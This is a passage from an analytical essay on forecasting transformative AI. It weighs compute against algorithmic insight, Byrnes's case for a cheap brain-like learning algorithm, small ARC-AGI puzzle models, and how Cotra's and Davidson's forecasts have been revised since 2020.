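The data are too weak to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, so the −0.10 reflects only how headcounts moved with prices and model size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted 90% of its R&D compute to experiments in 2024 and only 10% to final training runs. An error of that size would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

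The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments are informative about large models. Gundlach and colleagues trained models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 and could still see that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. If most good ideas show up that clearly at small sizes, raw compute is the right measure and clever researchers can save a lot of it. If some ideas work in small models and fail in big ones, or the reverse, researchers will have to keep running bigger tests.

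*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits research. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to growth in compute, so halving that growth halves all AI progress. Whitfill and his colleagues applied this to METR's time horizon, using OpenAI's projections of its spending. They project that AI will be able to do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than the trend implies, and that an 80% success rate will come seven years later than the trend implies.

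They checked part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, which supports their account of what compute does for a given algorithm. The check doesn't test their assumption about where new algorithms come from. That assumption is hard to test with past data because staff numbers at the leading companies were also growing two- to threefold a year, so progress that seems to come from compute might have come from hiring.

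### What past ideas cost

Barnett looked at how much compute researchers had used to develop ideas that worked. He listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation in the original experiments for each. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. One RTX 4090 at full speed could do the same computation in under six days.

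A quarter of the 36 innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so testing them took almost no computation, though some of the tests needed a lot of hardware. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if no researcher could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or own more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

These compute figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out failed experiments and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a big model, which may take much more compute than the original paper. The list also leaves out anything that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, so some of them could have made the same discoveries with less.

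The compute behind each innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trend continues, a typical innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, 25,000 times as much as the Transformer. Perhaps ideas that need little compute are running out, or perhaps researchers use whatever compute they have. Either way, Barnett's results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that compute alone limits research, at least for the ideas of the past decade.

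### If machines do the research

Human research labour can't grow two- to threefold a year for long, since the world would run out of researchers. AI could do the research instead, and better algorithms would let the same chips do more of it. Some people therefore expect a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up with no new hardware.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that an intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. It must also need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly across the tasks it can do. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, meaning the number of times capability or efficiency doubles when cumulative research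 doubles. The explosion requires both returns to stay above 1. The estimate for capability is 3.45, but the estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so even whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so 49% is too high if Whitfill and Wu's complements estimate is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that such an explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they have to.

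*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI research would reach the threshold, where progress sustains its own acceleration, if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. The paper suggests that the staff exaggerated, but also that the effect is growing.

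In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. On that estimate, scarce compute would slow automated research but not stop it.

### Laboratories with less compute

Some companies already have to do research with much less compute than their rivals, which makes them a rough natural experiment. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese models should be well behind if compute matters most, but at least one of these companies should sometimes take the lead if ideas matter more.

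The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best that companies offer only as a service. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The real gap could be longer, because companies may have reached the same score sooner with unreleased models.

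Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to.

We can convert these delays into compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

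| Delay | Equivalent gap in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 93 days | 2 times |
| 4 to 6 months | 2.5 to 4 times |
| 8 to 10 months | 6 to 10 times |

The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. On private tests, the leading open models, which are Chinese, trail by about as much as this difference in compute alone would predict. They do better on public tests. A country's total only roughly indicates how much compute one company can use, so the match may be partly luck, but it is no evidence that scarcity has led these companies to much better algorithms.

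According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was still surprised that the gap hadn't widened, given the differences in compute. He also thought that closed models tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he described Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 as a case of scaling up known methods well, whereas DeepSeek had got close to the frontier in January 2025 by copying the new idea of reasoning models unusually quickly.

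A company that starts six months later has an easier task, because it can read what others have published and skip the experiments that failed. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3. The true proportion is probably lower, because companies tend to cite their own work.

Chinese companies have also depended on American chips and models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap between Chinese models and the frontier could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and cracks down on distillation. The more it grows, the more credit American chips and models deserve, relative to the companies' own ideas, for having kept Chinese models within three months of the frontier.

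Plenty of compute isn't enough either. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies and shares the largest known AI data centre with Anthropic. It may have chosen to spend little on Ergo, but the example fits the idea that skill can gain a company a few months, while hardware roughly determines how long a lag it can tolerate.

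### Large ideas or many small ones

Even if research doesn't need ever more compute, a forecaster still has to know whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks that innovation is mostly an accumulation of small improvements and that AI is unlikely to be an exception. Barnett's list and the fairly smooth record of chess programs both fit this view. Small steps make forecasting easier, because their sum changes slowly and an extrapolated trend will be roughly right.

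Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Without the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, their estimate would fall to less than tenfold, or about 1.2-fold a year. Over 30 years, the faster rate gives 9.7 orders of magnitude of progress and the slower one 2.7. Anyone who extrapolates the faster rate is assuming that an advance as valuable as the Transformer will appear about once a decade.

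Large jumps make the date much harder to predict, but they don't make a forecast too late on average, since a trend that happens to include one will be too fast. Paradigm changes are the extreme case. Yudkowsky's history includes two in the 32 years between *Mind Children* and Cotra's report. If such changes come at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one is 46% over ten years and 85% over 30, though two events are very little evidence for a rate.

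The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast AI directly from the field's past insights. It listed the important ones, assumed that new ones arrive at a steady rate, and assigned probabilities to different values for the fraction of necessary insights already found. The forecast depends largely on that fraction. Suppose it took 70 years to find the insights we have now. If they are 90% of those needed, the rest will take about eight more years, but if they are half, the rest will take another 70.

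Another problem with counting insights is that they aren't equally important. A list would give the Transformer the same weight as a slightly better way to adjust parameters, although the measured gains differ by a factor of hundreds. It's also doubtful that insights arrive at a steady rate if faster computers help people find them. Still, the model includes missing knowledge as a possible cause of delay, which Cotra's calculation mostly leaves out.

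### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against relying on insight is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning. According to the summary in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems by hand, but that since the 1950s, and more obviously since 2010, the breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that keep improving with more compute.

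This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that the next paradigm will replace brute force with knowledge. Deep learning did the opposite when a general learning method overtook the techniques researchers had spent years working out by hand to recognise objects in pictures. Someone who takes Sutton's lesson seriously should expect the next big idea to be another way of using more compute.

But somebody had to invent the simple methods, so Sutton's history is better evidence about which ideas last than about whether ideas matter. The Transformer fits his description of such methods, and it was also the most valuable new idea in language modelling.

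Sutton attributes the pattern to the steady fall in the price of computing. A researcher who spends five years adding human knowledge to a program gets worse results than one who waits for faster machines, as long as machines keep getting faster. If compute grows 1.34-fold a year instead of fivefold, waiting helps much less. The gains from improving a method by hand might then last longer than at any time since the 1950s, although there is no example from modern AI to check this against.

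### How much better algorithms could get

Algorithmic progress has a limit, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, though it describes itself as a rough research note.

The estimate starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. Forethought compares this with the 10²⁹ FLOP it assumed would be needed to train GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, algorithms as good as the brain's would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds four to ten more because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the brain evolved through blind search, and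 it has to fit in a skull. The total is nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Most of this is guesswork. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP matched people, the gap between it and the brain would be three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint would fall to ten. The four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain can't be checked against any existing system. The part up to the brain's level is better supported, because humans show that such learning is possible. However, Byrnes's proposed paradigm is the only route to it discussed so far that wouldn't depend on very large training runs.

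Forethought also estimates the room left in hardware.

| | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chips of the current kind | about 2 |
| All conventional chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by all of the sun's output | about 14 |

If hardware grew fivefold a year, it would use up the 11 orders of magnitude of growth available on Earth in about 16 years. Even with the sun's whole output, it would reach the limit in less than 30. Software improving threefold a year would use up its 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement in 25 years, and at tenfold a year it would do so in 12. Neither rate could continue for three decades, however many good ideas people had.

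If AI could use all the energy available on Earth, software and hardware would have about equal room to improve, but reaching that hardware limit would require increasing the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. In the nearer future, if chips stay within the current paradigm and AI grows to use 10% to 30% of today's electricity, total AI compute can rise by about four orders of magnitude, a third as many as Forethought expects from software.

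## The case for an undiscovered, much cheaper learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers will eventually discover a learning algorithm so efficient that it could train a human-level mind from scratch on one gaming graphics card. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models don't have it. In his view, AI companies compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering, and forecasters then extrapolate how much more of both the companies will need.

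Byrnes's high standard for human-level AI is that it should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue, all without human help. People have done this without any non-human intelligence assigning them tasks. Byrnes expects that language models never will, whatever extra training or tools companies give them, though he doesn't argue for that prediction in the essay.

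### Evidence from the cortex

Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from a random state. People use that one algorithm to learn to see, talk and move, and to invent new sciences.

Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply the argument to the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit in the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection with anything their ancestors did on the savannah, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for each one separately.

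A person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without a research project first. Byrnes says most people who work on language models expect future AIs to do the research needed for each new use of AI. He expects a good enough learner won't need that research.

People are good evidence that such a learner is possible, but weaker evidence that it would be easy to find or very different from what researchers already have. Even a short genome can take a huge search to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a practically useful simulation, so Byrnes concludes that the algorithm is still undiscovered. But Cannell thinks the brain's method is nothing special, and if he is right, a complete theory of the cortex might describe something researchers already use.

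### Byrnes's numbers

| | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware needed for training and running | about one gaming graphics card |
| Training compute | a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time between the two | 0 to 2 years |
| Arrival | probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022. A thousandth of its training compute is about 2×10²² FLOP, which is a third of the computation a person's brain does in its first 20 years, by Byrnes's estimate of the brain's speed.

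One RTX 4090 would take about eight years to do that many operations at its standard speed, or one year if the algorithm could use the card's faster low-precision operations. Byrnes says training on a single card might take "many months", so he must be assuming low precision or expecting to need less compute. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten Nvidia H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running at about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s each would need a little over three weeks, which is close to his estimate.

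The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is more unusual. Byrnes notes that the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years for language models. He attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but he thinks imitation naturally stops at existing human knowledge. The new algorithm would work more like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It would have to work everything out for itself, so it would be useless for a long time. But if it could reach human-level understanding this way, Byrnes thinks more training would take it further with little extra research. Children who grow up without exposure to grammatical language do something similar when they create their own, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

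Byrnes's arrival dates, 2030 to 2050, are surprisingly close to Cotra's. The end of his range is only two years before her median, even though he estimates that the AI will need about a trillionth of the compute in her medium-horizon anchor. If he is right, compute stopped being the obstacle years ago, and the date depends on when somebody has the idea, which he has no way to calculate. He points out that deep learning was a backwater until 2012 and that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, so a lot can happen in five years. He sets his lower limit at 2030 because he has the impression that nobody is close to finding the algorithm.

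### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with Paul Christiano, that if a far more powerful way to build AI existed, somebody would have found it already. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the nuclear chain reaction, which had to wait until physicists understood the nucleus. Progress in AI may similarly depend on something researchers don't yet understand.

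The objection gets stronger the less compute the algorithm is supposed to need. At the RTX 4090's price, 2×10²² FLOP costs about $4,000. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the same amount would have cost less than $70,000 a decade before that card came out. Many university laboratories could have paid that, though perhaps not for the hundreds of failed attempts that might come first. Byrnes's examples of suitcases and baseball bats don't support his case much here either, because few people were trying to reinvent them, whereas thousands of researchers have been looking for better learning algorithms.

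His best example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for generations, and there was a $1 million prize for one. Nobody had succeeded, but a proof might still exist, and it might even be simple.

### Would it be so different?

Another objection is that a new paradigm would just be a different kind of machine learning. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously in how well they perform with the same compute, and cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and Transformers.

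The Transformer example gives Byrnes some support, since Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of roughly 3,200-fold for a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. But he needs a larger jump, because Grok 4 took 25,000 times the compute he expects to need and still fell short of his standard. A second change with a gain about eight times as large as the Transformer's isn't absurd, but nobody has measured one that large.

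A comment on the essay makes a better objection. Researchers will have a worse version of the algorithm before they have the efficient one, perhaps a version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. AI companies could run that version on their existing data centres and combine it with language models. The commenter therefore expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

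The commenter also doubts that a simple idea takes little work to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of what makes a modern language model work, yet researchers took many years to work this out. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

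Byrnes answers that slow progress would require a specific obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He expects that once people understand the main idea, they will find whatever tricks are missing in the 100,000 or so existing papers on the details of the brain. In July 2026 he added that the long series of improvements to language models came from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like learner wouldn't share.

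The commenter's account seems more likely to me, because first versions are normally inefficient and companies have huge clusters to run them on. If it's right, compute would matter again. A thousand human lifetimes of computation is about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used, so the first working version could appear wherever the most compute is, although a lack of hardware wouldn't delay it for long.

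### Could language models get there first?

Byrnes disagrees with people who expect language models to reach superintelligence before any other paradigm gets started. He wrote in 2025 that we would probably find out who is right "quite soon".

Others accept that a new paradigm is coming but expect language models to discover it. The discovery would then be part of the automation of AI research that forecasters already try to model. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way that Google and programming tools do. He also isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone who works on safety, but it matters to a forecaster, because if AI does the searching, more compute allows more searching, and the date of the discovery depends partly on compute.

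Events in 2026 tested both replies on Byrnes's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its language model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these points lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

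On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

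Byrnes's point about undiscovered ideas still holds, because people missed the proof for 167 years. He was also right that a hard problem needn't have an extremely long solution, at least compared with the first version of the proof. A proof posted five days later, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked by computer, takes 76,000 lines.

But he had also imagined an opponent who said that the hypothesis would have been resolved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI. The hypothesis was resolved even though the money went into AI. Claude contributed far more than a search engine does, and the result went beyond existing human knowledge. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a language model will find the next learning algorithm.

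The proof is weaker evidence about whether language models can carry out large projects alone. Alpöge chose the problem and says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in September is a better example of independent work. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days, with limited human guidance, to do work that people had expected to take years. But Claude started from a proof that mathematicians already had.

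In both projects, a computer checked the work. ARC Prize (2025), an organisation that runs contests for AI reasoning, had concluded that current systems could reliably automate tasks if the underlying model's knowledge covered the field and there was a way to verify the answers. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. A founder may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, so Byrnes's prediction about billion-dollar companies remains open.

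A researcher can test a candidate learning algorithm by training a small version and seeing how well it learns, although no program can prove that the algorithm will reach human level. If Byrnes is right that full training takes a few weeks on ten chips, AI agents could test thousands of candidates in an ordinary data centre. His low compute estimate therefore weakens his case that people, rather than AI agents, will have to make the discovery.

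### Small models that solve puzzles

Byrnes expects the new algorithm to come from researchers who play with "toy models" and publish the results, and he expects these models to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. This makes his view hard to test in advance, because he predicts the same unimpressive results that we would see if he were wrong.

The best-known recent toy models solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

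*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters, about a 6,000th as many as GPT-3. Its design, inspired by the brain, has one part for slow planning and another for fast, detailed work. Trained on about 1,000 examples and no text, the network solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

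In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) got better results with the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler network with 7 million parameters. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes, and revises both for up to 16 rounds. Training it for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s. Even if the GPUs ran at full speed, that is only about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/20,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

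Others have managed with even less. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, for about 20 minutes each on a gaming GPU. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small, fairly ordinary Transformer in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090.

| System | Parameters | First version of ARC-AGI | Second, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
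| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's Transformer | small | 44% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Several follow-up experiments suggest a more ordinary explanation for these scores than reasoning that needs little compute. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on those from the second. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

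- Replacing the brain-inspired design with an ordinary Transformer of the same size cost only about five percentage points.
- Letting the model revise its answer once, instead of not at all, added 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Training only on the puzzles in the test, without the other 560 practice puzzles, reduced the score from 41% to 31%.

The last result means that most of the score came from learning the particular test puzzles. The model trains on each puzzle's example pairs, but not its answer, and learns to connect the puzzle's rule with an identifying label. When it solves the puzzle, it gets only the new grid and the label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on.

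The Tiny Recursive Model has the same limitation. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy that scored 40%. When they gave it wrong labels, it scored zero. Its official score also depends on a vote among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured grids, and without the vote the score fell to 29.25%. After training, repeatedly revising an answer helped little, since the copy already scored 38.25% after the first step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model often settles on the first stable answer it reaches, whether or not it is correct.

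A network that can extract a rule from three examples with so little compute is still impressive. But Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the harder puzzles without a neural network, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. Like chess, these puzzles take far less compute than people once assumed, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a mind that can learn anything would need. The small models also transfer little between tasks. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored highest on Sudoku (87.4%) scored zero on mazes.

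Larger systems have since scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the harder puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, 25,000 times as many as the Tiny Recursive Model, compressed to run on four modest graphics cards. Frieder attributes its score to many complementary choices rather than any single idea.

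Frieder's system also scored 75.56% on the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card. It tried moves, wrote down the rules it had confirmed and reused its notes later, but its parameters did not change during the games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of 62.7% for a leading commercial model, at a cost of $26,000, though on a different set of games. Byrnes defines intelligence as the ability to figure out things one doesn't already know. Language models can now do some of this on a small scale, although the one Frieder used had already gone through an expensive training run elsewhere.

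### Researchers betting on a new method

Some of the people who did most to create modern AI also think it lacks an important idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise much worse than people do, and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, which is close to Byrnes's range.

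Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta around the same time to start a company that builds world models. He argues that an AI can't learn how the physical world works just by predicting text, and should instead learn to predict what will happen in it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay with Rich Sutton, Silver argued that AI has to learn from its own experience to get far beyond what people know. Silver's view is the closest of the three to Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero.

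None of them has endorsed the idea that one gaming card would be enough. Sutskever's company had raised about $3 billion by the time of the interview, enough to buy nearly two million RTX 4090s. He argued that this put the company closer to its rivals than it seemed, because they spend much of their compute on serving customers. He also said that researchers had developed AlexNet and the Transformer on a few dozen chips at most. So he thinks a new idea can start small, but he has raised enough money to test it at a much larger scale than Byrnes thinks necessary.

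## How the forecasts have fared since 2020

It is too early to tell whether Cotra's 2052 date is right. She defined transformative AI as AI that would raise economic growth to about 30% a year, and so far AI has had no large effect on growth. But there are now six years of data on the rates of progress her model assumed, and she and others have changed their forecasts several times.

### Three revisions

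Cotra was the first to revise her own date, moving her median from 2050 to about 2040 in 2022. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce the rest, and she was less convinced that training needed long horizons. She wrote that these changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI helps to improve AI. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from doing 20% of human work, by economic value, to being able to do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

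In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and found Davidson's rates far too low. With Crox's changes, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

### Expected and actual growth

In his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain why Cotra's date now looks too late. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Alexander attributes the error mainly to their estimate that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, when the actual rate was threefold.

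The measured growth rate of physical compute alone is also 3.6-fold a year. The forecasters' rate for it must have been about 2.8-fold, since 2.8 times 1.3 is 3.6.

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. At a steady growth rate, the time needed to cross it is

years = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth in effective compute)

We can use this to correct the two inputs one at a time.

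| | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast more than eight years earlier, while correcting only the assumed growth in physical compute moves it less than four. This comparison slightly overstates the contribution of algorithms, because their measured progress depended on growing budgets. If physical compute had grown only 2.8-fold a year, algorithms would probably not have improved threefold.

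Cotra assumed slower progress than her main source had found, but this accounts for less than half of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, or a 1.7-fold improvement a year. At that rate, the gap would have taken 18 years to cross. The other five years of the error come from the difference between image recognition and language models. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, while frontier developers were working on hard ones.

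The threefold rate is uncertain. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 14 years at the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and about eight at Ho's guess of tenfold. Growth also needn't be steady. Counting 22 years from 2020 gives 2042, but Cotra's date was ten years later because she expected growth to slow.

### A lower requirement

Faster growth alone doesn't bring Davidson's date to 2030. Crox also cut the compute requirement, a change Alexander doesn't mention. Davidson had assumed that training an AI able to do all human work would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a million times as much effective compute as training one able to do 1% of the work. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that their training took roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Working up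 from there, Crox arrived at a requirement of 2×10³² FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None (central settings) | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios with different assumptions about automation and future growth, and their dates average about 2030.

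The lower requirement moved the date more than the growth rates did, but it has much weaker support, because Crox thought the true share of research tasks could be anything from 1% to 10%. The corrected growth rates alone bring the forecast to the early or middle 2030s, so anyone who expects human-level AI sooner must also think that Cotra and Davidson set the requirement too high.

### A bad input or a bad method

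Alexander believes Cotra's method was sound. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from giant data centres, as she expected, and effective compute has proved a useful way to measure it. He finds it impressive that correcting one or two numbers in a 2020 model gives a forecast that still looks reasonable in 2026. He concludes that a single bad estimate can ruin an otherwise good project.

A writer replying on the forum LessWrong argues that the method failed, and compares Cotra's model to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the number of car dealerships in the United States. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the result has none either. The writer thinks the anchors were guesses of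 that kind, and that averaging several of them hid the problem.

The data so far support Alexander on growth but not yet on the anchors. People have been able to measure and correct the terms for money, chips and algorithms. His claim that the anchors match how far AI seems to have come and how far it still has to go is an impression, and nobody can test a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP until human-level AI either arrives or fails to arrive at that level of compute.

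A commenter on Alexander's review suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the date in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do so, because only one suitable study of progress in machine learning existed at the time. The commenter answered that she did have that freedom, since her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions and moved the date by ten years.

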